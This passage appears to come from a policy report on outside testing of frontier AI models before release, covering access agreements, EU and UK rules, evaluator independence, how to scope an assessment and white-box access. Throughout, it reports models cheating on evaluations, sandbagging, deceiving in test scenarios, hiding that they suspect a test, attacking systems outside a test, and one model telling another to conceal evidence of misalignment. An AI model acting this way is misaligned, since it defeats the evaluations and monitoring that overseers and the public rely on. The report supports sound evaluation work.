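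Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". De Zoete pointed out that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. He said its relationships cover models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", a more modest aim than testing every major model.

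On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let the US review their models first. The two companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days earlier. A senior American official said the administration wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

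That last claim is hard to reconcile with the British institute's testing of Astra only weeks before. Perhaps American authorities had finished reviewing Astra first, in which case a policy of reviewing models in sequence could leave the British less time to test without excluding them. Bloomberg described the request as a change of policy. It is also uncertain whether the request explains the Mythos 5.1 decision, since Anthropic did not publicly say why it had limited the model to American organisations.

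The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, made the announcement about Gemini 4 Argon on 12 October, and The Indian Express notes that he did not list all the models under test. Google was not one of the companies in the reported White House request, so the announcement does not show that the request had lapsed. Opus 5.5 and the two smaller GPT-6 models had been public for 20 days by then, so the institute could have tested their public versions without anyone's permission. Narayan said he was confident of continued access, but added that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

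Through the voluntary relationship, the institute had contacts at each developer and terms under which it could receive Astra at short notice. When access became doubtful, the two governments had an existing arrangement to restore. The relationship helped an evaluation run smoothly once it started, but it did not guarantee that the institute would receive any particular model, or that there would be a public explanation if it did not.

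Better drafting could narrow the gap a little. A developer could promise to tell the evaluator promptly if a third party asks it to withhold a model. It could also promise to supply a version with reduced safeguards after release if it cannot supply one before. Neither promise would override an instruction from the developer's own government.

In August, the British minister Narayan defended voluntary testing but did not rule out a law requiring tests before deployment, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Such a law would give the institute more power over models that companies want to sell in Britain. It would have had little effect on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering there.

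### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU has gone furthest in making access a duty. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, its term for large-scale harms, but does not require them to use external evaluators. Companies may sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Under Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories commit to having qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests.

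The Code allows two exceptions to its requirement for external evaluators. A signatory does not need them if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. It may also go ahead without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no one suitable. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

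This search period comes before the 20 business days that the Code treats as enough for most evaluations. A company that started searching only when the model was ready would need eight weeks to get results, plus time to agree a contract. The exception therefore gives developers a reason to find evaluators early. It could also reward a developer that offers unattractive terms and then reports that nobody suitable applied, so its effect depends heavily on how strictly regulators interpret "suitable". The Code is also vague about what counts as appropriate access.

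Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself to enforce the EU AI Act, and it can appoint independent experts to do so. Unlike institutes that rely on voluntary agreements, it can fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's power to demand access fits an investigation better than a routine test before launch. The Act grants it for cases where other information is insufficient or where there may be a systemic risk, and the Act applies to models that companies place on the European market. A developer can also comply with a demand for access without preparing anything for the inspectors, who will lose the first week if they have no working harness.

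The United States has no equivalent duty, but its government has bargaining power as a large customer. In May 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that developers be required to pass a security review to qualify for federal contracts, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. The rule would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models, or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. A company that did not want government work could presumably ignore the rule, unless Congress also created the enforcement office the group wants.

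### Whether long relationships weaken independence

The arguments so far favour long relationships, but these can seriously weaken an evaluator's independence. An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill for access to the next model has a reason to be lenient about the current one. The developer can influence a report without censoring it, because the evaluator knows it could get less time next year or be replaced. Meredith Whittaker called this structural capture in earlier work that Adan and colleagues draw on. Preparation makes the problem worse in one respect, because an evaluator that has built its tools and working habits around one developer has more to lose if the relationship ends.

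Direct evidence is scarce. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government institutes. In one exercise, Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud and impersonation, but Singapore's institute ran them on its own platform. Across the cases, evaluators who controlled the design of a test but not the computing power and model access it required were at most partially independent. This finding follows largely from the study's definition of partial independence, which is control over design and publication combined with reliance on resources that others can withdraw. The study is good evidence of how common this arrangement is, but it does not show that dependence changed what anyone reported.

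Evaluators can be blunt, as METR was about GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and SecureBio was about its weak refusals. Such reports are reassuring but not conclusive, because outsiders can't count the findings that evaluators softened or left out.

In the summer of 2026, for example, UK AISI described unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and in September it did not receive Mythos 5.1. There is no evidence that Anthropic was retaliating. OpenAI gave the institute Astra after the same report, and Anthropic's stated limit applied to every organisation outside the United States. Even so, an evaluator in that position would wonder whether its report had affected its access, and that doubt is enough to support the objection.

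The simplest protection is to give evaluators a right to publish that the developer cannot veto, except to withhold genuine secrets and dangerous details. The developer would still decide whom to invite next. A public record of who received access, and for how long, would help because readers could see if a critical evaluator was being given less time.

A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start, so that no single company could decide whether an evaluator can pay its staff. Because the Forum represents the developers, someone else would need to choose the recipients. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting the money, allocating it and selecting evaluators as separate problems. Pooled funding would not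 secure access to models, so a well-funded evaluator could still lack a checkpoint to test, as UK AISI did in September.

Brundage and colleagues also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between evaluators and developers, and standard terms to prevent a company from shopping for a favourable evaluator. A related idea is rotation, which comes from financial auditing, where American rules require the lead partner on a company's audit to step down after five years. The drawback in AI is that each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems, possibly in a few days. A developer could avoid most of this extra work by keeping standing agreements with several evaluators who have all tried their tools on its older models, and letting someone else choose which one leads on each release.

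Mandatory access would answer the objection most completely, because developers could no longer punish an evaluator by withholding a model. But it would also give whoever administers the law some of the influence that developers have now. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence. In September 2026, a government rather than a developer reportedly asked for British testers to wait.

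## Deciding what the evaluation will cover

An agreement entitles an evaluator to test a model, but it leaves open what the test should find out. The assessment scope settles this by answering five questions:

- Which version of the model will the evaluator test?
- Which risks does the evaluation cover, and which does it leave out?
- What claim about those risks will it check?
- Whose decision will the result inform?
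- What result would change that decision?

In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, an international network of government institutes from nine countries and the EU agrees that evaluators should state their purpose before they design or run anything. France's institute, INESIA, recommends starting from the decision the evaluation will inform. Its advice for evaluators short of time or money, as summarised in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), is to work out who will use the finding and which results would make them act differently.

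### Why the answers should come before the results

An evaluator that decides the scope of an evaluation after seeing the results can choose the answers that suit it, often without noticing. If METR had published only one of its estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, readers would have needed to know whether METR chose its rule for scoring the model's cheating before or after seeing the results.

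The choice of version creates the same problem. On SecureBio's DNA-screening task, a developer could accurately report that the safeguarded version refused, while a critic could do the same with the railfree version's results. If the scope is defined beforehand as underlying capability, the railfree result is the one that counts.

The more risks an evaluation tests for, the more likely it is to find an apparent increase in risk by chance. Suppose an evaluator runs ten independent tests on a model that is no more dangerous than its predecessor, and treats a higher score as real if chance would produce it only 5% of the time. The probability that at least one test meets that threshold is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If the evaluator focuses its report on that test, it raises a false alarm. A developer can make the opposite mistake by publicising only the tests that showed no increase. A short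 list of threats makes both mistakes less likely. METR organised its GPT-5 assessment around three: automation of AI research, "rogue replication" (a model spreading copies of itself outside human control) and sabotage.

A developer also needs to decide how to treat uncertainty when a result falls near the threshold that would change its decision. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, Canada's industry department, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. If a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that reaches 85%, this model's score is below the threshold, but its true accuracy may be above it. The developer could defensibly use the score alone or allow for the uncertainty. A company a week from launch has an obvious reason to prefer the score alone, which is the more lenient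 rule here, so it should choose before it knows the score.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers who sign it to define measurable tiers for the main risks, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. In their report to the EU's AI Office, they must also list foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. An evaluator could copy those conditions directly into the evaluation's scope.

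### Three kinds of claim

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook sorts the claims that evaluators test into three types, each needing a different set-up. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 cyber tasks in a standard harness, with a moderate budget and its safeguards on, and its predecessor solved 12 under the same conditions.

| Claim | Set-up it needs | What the score of 30 supports |
|---|---|---|
| Capability under strong elicitation: the model can, or cannot, do this kind of task | The strongest harness and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | The model can solve at least these 30 tasks, but might solve many more |
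| Controlled comparison: this model outperforms that one | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with shared or standardised harnesses | The new model is better under these conditions |
| Safeguard robustness: the protections withstand a certain kind of attacker | The strongest credible attack by that attacker | Almost nothing, because nobody attacked the safeguards |

The score is good evidence for the comparison because only the model changed. When METR added tasks to the set behind its time-horizon estimates and moved to new testing software, it retested models on the new set-up, according to OpenAI, so that the effects of the new tasks and software would not be mistaken for a change in the models.

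The same score is poor evidence that the model cannot do the other 70 tasks. The budget may have run out, or the harness may have failed halfway through a long task. One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something, but the evaluator must try as hard as a real attacker would before a failure shows that it can't. Nearly all reassuring claims about dangerous capabilities rest on failures, so they need the most demanding set-up.

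If the model refused 20 of the 70 tasks it failed, the score understates its capability. The refusals don't show that its safeguards are robust either, since an attacker would rephrase the request. A safeguard test therefore has to specify the kind of attacker and how much effort the attacker can make. OpenAI points out that allowing too little effort can miss a serious weakness, while allowing too much can exaggerate how likely or severe the problem is.

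The playbook does not settle how to evaluate claims about misalignment, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Evaluators of scheming or sabotage therefore have to word their own claims, and it helps to keep them modest. In three days, evaluators can test the claim that GPT-6 Astra falsifies data labels in fewer than 1% of runs of a specific simulated task, but not the claim that it is honest. Apollo's 10,000 runs support the narrower claim, though they don't show what Astra would do if it didn't suspect a test.

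### How free the evaluator is to look

How much an outside evaluation adds depends partly on who chose the questions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes three functions of outside assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. The evaluator may rerun some of the developer's tests, review whether they measure the right thing, or examine the reasoning that led from the results to the release decision. If a developer reports that its model falls just short of a threshold for automating AI research, an outsider can repeat those tests. Such checks can expose scoring errors and overconfident conclusions. The evaluator can also point out gaps in the developer's tests but does not fill them.

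In robustness work, evaluators choose how to search for dangerous abilities or attack the safeguards. This is the function that leaves them free to look where the developer has not. Supplementation gives the developer expertise or staff it lacks, such as a biosecurity specialist who designs a test for the developer's internal use. The specialist may be free to choose the method, but the developer has already decided where it needs help.

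In practice, evaluations mix these functions. For example, UK AISI devised its own attack on GPT-5.5's safeguards but used malicious queries that OpenAI supplied. The result is therefore independent evidence of how an attacker might get through, but weaker evidence about requests that OpenAI had not thought of. Stating the function of each part of an evaluation in its scope makes readers less likely to mistake a rerun of the developer's tests for an independent search.

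The Frontier Model Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, and that models near one might also benefit from robustness work. This saves scarce expert time. But the evidence that a model is far from the threshold usually comes from the developer's tests. If those tests fail to elicit a capability, an evaluator that reruns them will probably miss it too. Even a day of independent work on a model that looks harmless would provide some protection.

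### When the public gets a different model

Evaluators often test an earlier checkpoint than the one released to the public. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 acknowledged that METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, had tested earlier versions of the model, and that the final version had a longer context and better problem-solving. Those improvements were relevant to some of the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions in METR's tests.

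A model can also become more capable without any change to its weights, for example when the developer gives it a new tool. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that people use applications built on models rather than the models themselves. The scope should therefore identify the tools, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), reasoning setting and safeguards as well as the checkpoint.

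Whether a result from an earlier checkpoint applies to the released model depends on what the evaluator found. If the checkpoint could break into a network, the released model probably can too, because later refusal training tends to hide an ability rather than remove it. If the checkpoint failed, the result still applies only if nothing the developer did afterwards could have given the model the ability it lacked. The evaluator needs to retest safeguards whenever they change, whether the change strengthens or weakens them.

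For small changes, a test of the differences may be enough. The EU Code has criteria for this, which it applies to a new model and an older "safe reference model". The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are no higher, within a negligible margin of error.
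- No known difference in its design, abilities or safeguards is likely to increase the risk materially.

A developer could apply the same criteria to the tested checkpoint and the version it releases. The benchmark condition is hard to satisfy with a small number of tasks. If two versions each solve about 30 of 100 tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is roughly plus or minus 13 percentage points, so a real improvement of ten points could easily go unnoticed. With 1,000 tasks, the margin falls to about 4 points. Comparing the versions task by task narrows it somewhat. Under the Code, developers should allow a wide safety margin for such errors, but they may also use as a reference any model released before the Code's publication in July 2025, if they have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Such a model may never have been through the full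 assessment.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* can require a new assessment when further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use materially change a model's abilities. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change. Serious incidents and better evaluation methods can also require a new assessment, so a result may go out of date even if the model stays the same.

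In each case the developer decides whether a change is material. A signatory to the Code must justify to the AI Office its reliance on a reference model. Under a voluntary agreement, evaluators may have no say in the decision. It would be better if the developer listed every change since the tested checkpoint and the evaluator stated which of its findings it still considers valid. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but not whether the evaluator's results apply to it.

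Evaluators can also word the claim to cover later versions, as METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes for GPT-5. Such a claim needs a larger safety margin because it has to hold for a model that does not exist yet. Testing after release avoids this problem. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 that METR did without DeepSeek's involvement. An evaluator that waits until release can test the model the public has, but cannot influence the decision to release it.

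### A vague scope and a precise one

Suppose that an institute is about to test an unreleased model, and its scope says: "We will assess the model's cyber capabilities before release and report any concerns." The developer would happily agree to this, and nobody could tell afterwards whether the institute had done it. A precise version might look like this, with invented details:

| Question | Answer |
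|---|---|
| Version | The checkpoint of 3 March, with reduced safeguards and the highest reasoning setting. The developer will list all later changes. |
| Risks | Break-ins to small companies' networks by a criminal with basic hacking skills. Phishing, industrial equipment and the strength of the safeguards are excluded. |
| Claim | With the institute's best harness and $200 of computing per attempt, the model cannot take over any of five simulated networks without human help. |
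| Decision | The developer's head of safety will choose between general release and release to vetted customers. |
| Result that would change it | One complete takeover in 50 attempts, once a person has read the transcript and ruled out cheating, means vetted customers only. |

Writing the scope this way exposes a flaw while the institute can still fix it. Fifty failures do not show that the model "cannot" take over a network. If the attempts are independent and the networks equally hard, a model with a true success rate of 5.8% still has a 5% chance of failing all 50 times (0.942^50 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, an attacker would need about 17 attempts per success, at a cost of around $3,400, which a criminal could easily afford. OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider this expected cost per success as well as the success rate.

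To show that a takeover would cost at least $20,000 on average, the institute would have to rule out success rates above 1%. That would take about 300 consecutive failed attempts and $60,000 of computing. The institute can look for the money or make a weaker claim. Under the vague scope, it would probably have reported that the model took over no networks, which would have reassured readers more than it should have.

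The main guidance on what a plan should state is *Best Practice*, which the institutes of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026. It tells evaluators to begin with the purpose of the evaluation, then define exactly what they are measuring and what they have left out. They should explain why the chosen tasks are a fair measure, and separately score each component of what they are measuring. In the example, the institute would record whether the model found a flaw, whether it got in and whether it spread through the network, since a model that stops one step short of a takeover is more worrying than one that never gets in. Evaluators should also record the model version, the provider and all relevant settings.

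The document recommends preregistration, which UK AISI does by approving its experiments in advance. Evaluators may still adjust prompts and scoring if they record each change and its effect, but they should test these adjustments on different tasks from the ones they report. As a starting point, the network suggests a handful of tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. With only five simulated networks, that would leave one for the final result, so the institute would need extra networks to practise on.

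This mismatch arises because the guidance is for automated capability tests, which are mostly sets of questions. It does not cover tests of agents, safeguards or propensities, although many of its practices apply to agents too. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so it would not help the institute decide whether one takeover in 50 should restrict a release. That decision depends on a risk model, a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. UK AISI says the institutes have not agreed on whether evaluations should use one. In the example, the risk model involves the criminal with basic skills, and the institute has no basis for choosing between $3,400 and $20,000 without some idea of what that person could spend.

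### Leaving room for surprises

A fixed scope can miss risks that nobody expected. An institute that recorded only the results in the table would not notice if the model attacked systems outside the exercise, as Astra did in UK AISI's tests. Evaluators who write their plans months ahead are also likely to plan for the dangers of the previous model. A developer may also like a narrow scope because it can then announce, truthfully but misleadingly, that outside experts found nothing wrong.

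Evaluators can address much of this by reserving time in the plan for open exploration. The EU Code requires signatories to include open-ended testing that looks for unexpected behaviour. METR's template for developers' safety frameworks has separate headings for exploratory evaluation, open-ended red-teaming (attacking the model without a fixed script) and integrating the findings from both. In a five-day window, one expert might spend a day questioning the model by hand, as SecureBio's scientists did with Sol. That day is the easiest thing to cut when the schedule slips, so the scope should list it as part of the work.

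Exploration usually produces weaker evidence than a planned test, because someone who tries a hundred things in a day will probably see something odd by chance. Evaluators should therefore report exploratory findings separately and, if time allows, design a proper test of the important ones.

Planned work also produces unexpected findings, as METR's did when it found Sol cheating. The scope can include an instruction for reviewers to note anything strange, even if it doesn't affect the score, and the agreement should let the evaluator report such findings even though they fall outside the scope.

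## Access to the model and to information about it

An evaluator with a precise scope still needs the means to carry out the evaluation. It can't measure a model's underlying capability if the model refuses to answer its questions, and it can't rule out from scores alone that the model failed deliberately. How much it can learn depends on how deeply it can examine the model and on what the developer tells it.

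Charnock and colleagues treat model access and information separately because neither can fully replace the other. Even with every training record, an evaluator who had only ordinary access to the model would find it very hard to detect a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. An evaluator with a complete copy of the model might still be unable to tell whether training had rewarded it for hiding its reasoning.

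### How deeply an evaluator can examine a model

With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts to the model and reads its responses. The developer may also provide earlier checkpoints, a version with reduced safeguards, reasoning traces and a way to switch off the filters. METR had this kind of access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Black-box access is enough to find many dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, but it can't reveal anything that the evaluator's prompts fail to trigger. Nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so the reliability of a clean result depends on how well the evaluator chose them. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards).

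Grey-box access gives the evaluator a limited view of the model's internal workings and some control over them. One example is access to log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each token. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only sample answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.95). With log-probabilities, the evaluator can write out the answer and calculate its probability from the probability of each token. This calculation covers only one exact wording of the answer and, if the model reasons before it answers, only one line of reasoning.

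Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning the model on the evaluator's own data. If a little fine-tuning brings out a skill, the model probably had most of it already, and evaluators who relied on ordinary prompting would have underestimated it. Evaluators with grey-box access still have to infer much of what happens between the prompt and the answer.

White-box access removes most of that guesswork. The evaluator can read and change the model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing a prompt. The evaluator can also use gradients, which show how small changes to those values would alter the output, and examine the filters separately from the model. These methods allow a systematic search for whatever makes the model misbehave. On models whose weights are public, they have uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting missed. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues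 knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full white-box access on a closed model, so its value there is still extrapolated from models with public weights. White-box access also can't reveal facts that are not in the model, such as how the developer monitors it or what it did when staff used it internally.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues sort information about a model into four types: its training data, how the developer will deploy it, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. Each can change how an evaluator interprets a score. For example, an evaluator who reads the system prompt may learn that the model failed to answer dangerous questions because the developer had told it not to. They then combine model access, information and time into three access levels, each including everything in the one before.

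| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box queries, checkpoints, a version without refusal training, reasoning traces, filters that can be switched off | Fine-tuning, control over sampling, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | All activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, full access to the filters |
| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt and tools, statements about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | Tool configurations and settings, detailed methods of internal tests | Breakdown of datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, staff access rules |
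| Time | At least 20 business days | The same | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |
| Matching term in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row is the authors' interpretation. Under the EU Code, evaluators should have "appropriate" access, which may mean any of those three standards, but the Code does not define what each involves. For AL1, the authors rely partly on the Code's rules for monitoring after release, under which outside evaluators must receive reasoning traces and the model version with the fewest safeguards. They conclude that signatories probably have to provide the same access before release, because the costs and security risks should be similar.

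Charnock and colleagues think that AL2 is "clearly within reach" because of what developers have already done. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes several versions of their filters, along with details of how these work. Companies have also offered fine-tuning and log-probabilities in the past. Each item does seem within reach, but the paper gives no example of one evaluator receiving all of them for one new model. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that they worked from public information, that the Code is open to other readings, and that following best practice may not be enough to comply with it.

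On time alone, most of the evaluations since 2024 with published windows would fall short of even AL1.

Researchers already use the access-level labels inconsistently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, adopts AL1 to AL3 but places raw reasoning traces and system prompts at AL2. Charnock and colleagues place both at AL1. A developer could therefore promise "AL1 access" in good faith and leave out the traces that the evaluator was counting on. An agreement should list the items to be provided and use the level only as shorthand.

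### What a refusal or a failure can hide

Ordinary test scores are hard to interpret without two of the AL1 items, the reduced-safeguard model and the reasoning traces.

Developers can remove safeguards in stages. In its 2025 survey of developers, the Future of Life Institute distinguished an interface with its filters disabled from a "helpful-only" model, which also lacks refusal training, as does the railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with only its filters disabled may still refuse requests, so an evaluator that asks for "reduced safeguards" should specify which ones.

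When a model refuses a task, evaluators can't tell how well it could have done it, as SecureBio's tests of GPT-5 illustrate. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, the safeguarded version refused every prompt in SecureBio's agent tasks and long-form tests. The helpful-only version scored 0.975 on a task called Fragment Design, close to the perfect score of the equivalent version of o3, but only 0.15 on a task that involved automating a laboratory procedure, where the human baseline was 0.22.

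An evaluator that wants to know the most a model can do should test both the helpful-only and safeguarded versions and rely on the higher score. On SecureBio's question sets, where refusals were rare, the helpful-only version scored lower than the safeguarded one on four of five tests. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the helpful-only version scored 42.9% and the safeguarded version 53.7%. The two checkpoints were 13 days apart, and the system card does not explain the difference in scores.

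For claims about behaviour, the right version to test depends on which model the claim is about. Apollo Research found that GPT-5 acted deceptively in about 4% of runs in scenarios designed to provoke deception, while the helpful-only version did so in 28%. The 4% figure is the better guide to the model the public received, but the higher rate is relevant to what could happen if someone removed its safety training.

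Reasoning traces help explain failures that are not refusals. A model that gives a wrong answer may lack the ability, have run into a broken task, or be sandbagging, and the trace can help an evaluator tell which. METR used another OpenAI model, o4-mini, to screen 789 of GPT-5's runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. METR's staff also read some traces themselves and found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of evaluation. In one run it correctly named the METR task it was working on, though in others it guessed the wrong organisation.

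OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to reasoning traces since GPT-5, but Apollo's access to that model's traces was rate-limited, which restricts how many runs an evaluator can check. More fundamentally, a trace is good evidence only if training has not rewarded the model for keeping incriminating thoughts out of it. Evaluators have to ask the developer about this, because they can't establish it by reading more traces.

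### What METR asked about GPT-5

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 is the best-documented case of an evaluator using a developer's written assurances as evidence. OpenAI provided access to the model, reasoning traces for some of the tests, and all the key background information that METR requested. The GPT-5 system card summarises three assumptions that METR considered important and gives examples of OpenAI's statements supporting each.

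| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI stated |
|---|---|
| Training gave GPT-5 no incentive to hide relevant information or make the results misleading | Nobody had artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and there was no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning |
| GPT-5 was unlikely to be much better than earlier models at sandbagging or sabotaging research | The capabilities METR measured fitted the trend in training compute, and there was no particular reason to think the traces were harder to monitor than METR would assume |
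| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the core results, and of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve performance |

METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to strategically mislead them or sabotage AI development, or to be capable of rogue replication. It also thought these conclusions would still hold after further development, as long as the improvement was no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5.

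The measurements alone could not support all of METR's conclusions about GPT-5. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, but it had not taken rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging, so a sufficiently capable model could have undermined the tests. METR argued that doing so undetected would have required a leap in the model's capabilities, or in its ability to reason without leaving evidence in the traces. It judged such a leap unlikely after reviewing information from OpenAI, so this step of the argument depends on OpenAI's assurances.

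The system card reports that the background information gave METR "much higher confidence" in its conclusions than in previous pre-deployment evaluations. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) makes a more modest claim, that OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that the measured capabilities and monitoring results were not misleading. Neither account claims that METR would have reached the opposite conclusion without this information.

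METR was relying on the developer's word. When it evaluated the next model in the series, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it stated that it had not independently verified the assurances and was assuming they were true. "No known evidence" also covers only what the people answering knew, and another team at a large company may have evidence they are unaware of. Evaluators should ask who gave each answer and whom they consulted. Still, a written statement is better than none, because it shows readers exactly which facts the conclusion depends on and lets them hold the developer accountable if one turns out to be false.

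The assurances for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were also more useful than those for GPT-5 in one respect. For GPT-5, OpenAI had said it knew of no technique or tool that would drastically improve performance. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it said it had shared any such techniques with METR, which could then try them itself. OpenAI also said that it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

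METR left general sabotage inside the company out of that evaluation, partly because a convincing assessment might require much closer collaboration with the developer. The available access therefore helped determine the scope. Ideally, evaluators would decide the scope first and then get the access it requires.

By June 2026, METR had turned the questions into a questionnaire, and OpenAI supplied updated answers to its key claims for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer can draft most answers to a standing questionnaire while the model is still in training, then check which have changed. OpenAI also told METR about incidents from its internal use of Sol, including some in which the model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment.

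METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught such behaviour, because it suggested that the company would also catch worse. But METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might only have learned to evade the monitoring. METR considers it impossible to check for this in a traditional evaluation before release, since that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, not just more access to the model.

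### The argument for white-box access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), concerns models' growing tendency to recognise tests, a problem that assurances and reasoning traces can't fully solve. An evaluator can count how often a model mentions in its trace that it suspects a test, but if the model suspects one without saying so, the trace shows no sign of it.

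The paper's best evidence that this matters comes from a joint project by Apollo and OpenAI on the o3 model. The researchers edited the model's reasoning and measured how often it then took covert actions. When they removed reasoning about being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning directly.

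Anthropic's work on its Mythos Preview model provides evidence that models can suspect a test without writing it down. Anthropic found signs of test awareness in the model's activations at a rate of 6.5%, while the model mentioned its suspicion at a rate of only 0.8%. Using a different method, which translates activations into text, Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time. These tools can be wrong about what an activation represents, so the 6.5% and 16% figures are imprecise, but both suggest that traces miss much of the awareness.

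Apollo and AVERI conclude that evaluators should receive, at minimum:

- raw reasoning traces
- fine-tuning access
- reduced-safeguard versions of the model
- all relevant tools
- intermediate activations

They also ask for "steerable endpoints", interfaces that let an evaluator suppress the model's internal signs of test awareness and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. Finally, they want outside evaluators to get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary.

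Parity is the most persuasive of these requests. If a developer needed activations to reach its own conclusion about a model, outsiders without them can't properly check that conclusion. Parity is also easy to define in advance, because the developer already knows which tools its staff use.

The broader argument has some gaps. Apollo's business is testing models, so it has an interest in deeper access, and its examples come from developers' own work or a joint project with a developer. They show that deeper access can reveal hidden awareness, but not that outsiders with such access would have changed a release decision. Suppressing one internal signal may also alter other behaviour, in which case the evaluator is no longer testing quite the same model. "White-box" is also a slightly misleading name for this package of access. Editing a reasoning trace, for example, requires a special interface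 but not a copy of the weights, and that difference matters a great deal for security.

### The case against deep access

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and monitoring. Log-probabilities can reveal details of the model's architecture. An evaluator that works for several companies may unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack.

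Hurel and colleagues set out these risks in most detail. Their report, which Google supported, draws on three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts in total. They identify seven security risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities from knowledge of how the developer built it
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
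- access that continues after it should have ended

They then rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. They rate the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous overall, with high ratings for manipulation, safeguard bypass and misuse. Reading the weights rates high for theft. But risk doesn't simply increase with the depth of access. Ordinary queries rate high for safeguard bypass, and medium for theft because someone can train a copy on enough of a model's answers. Information carries risks too, since training data rates high for reconstruction and a person could study all of it without ever using the model.

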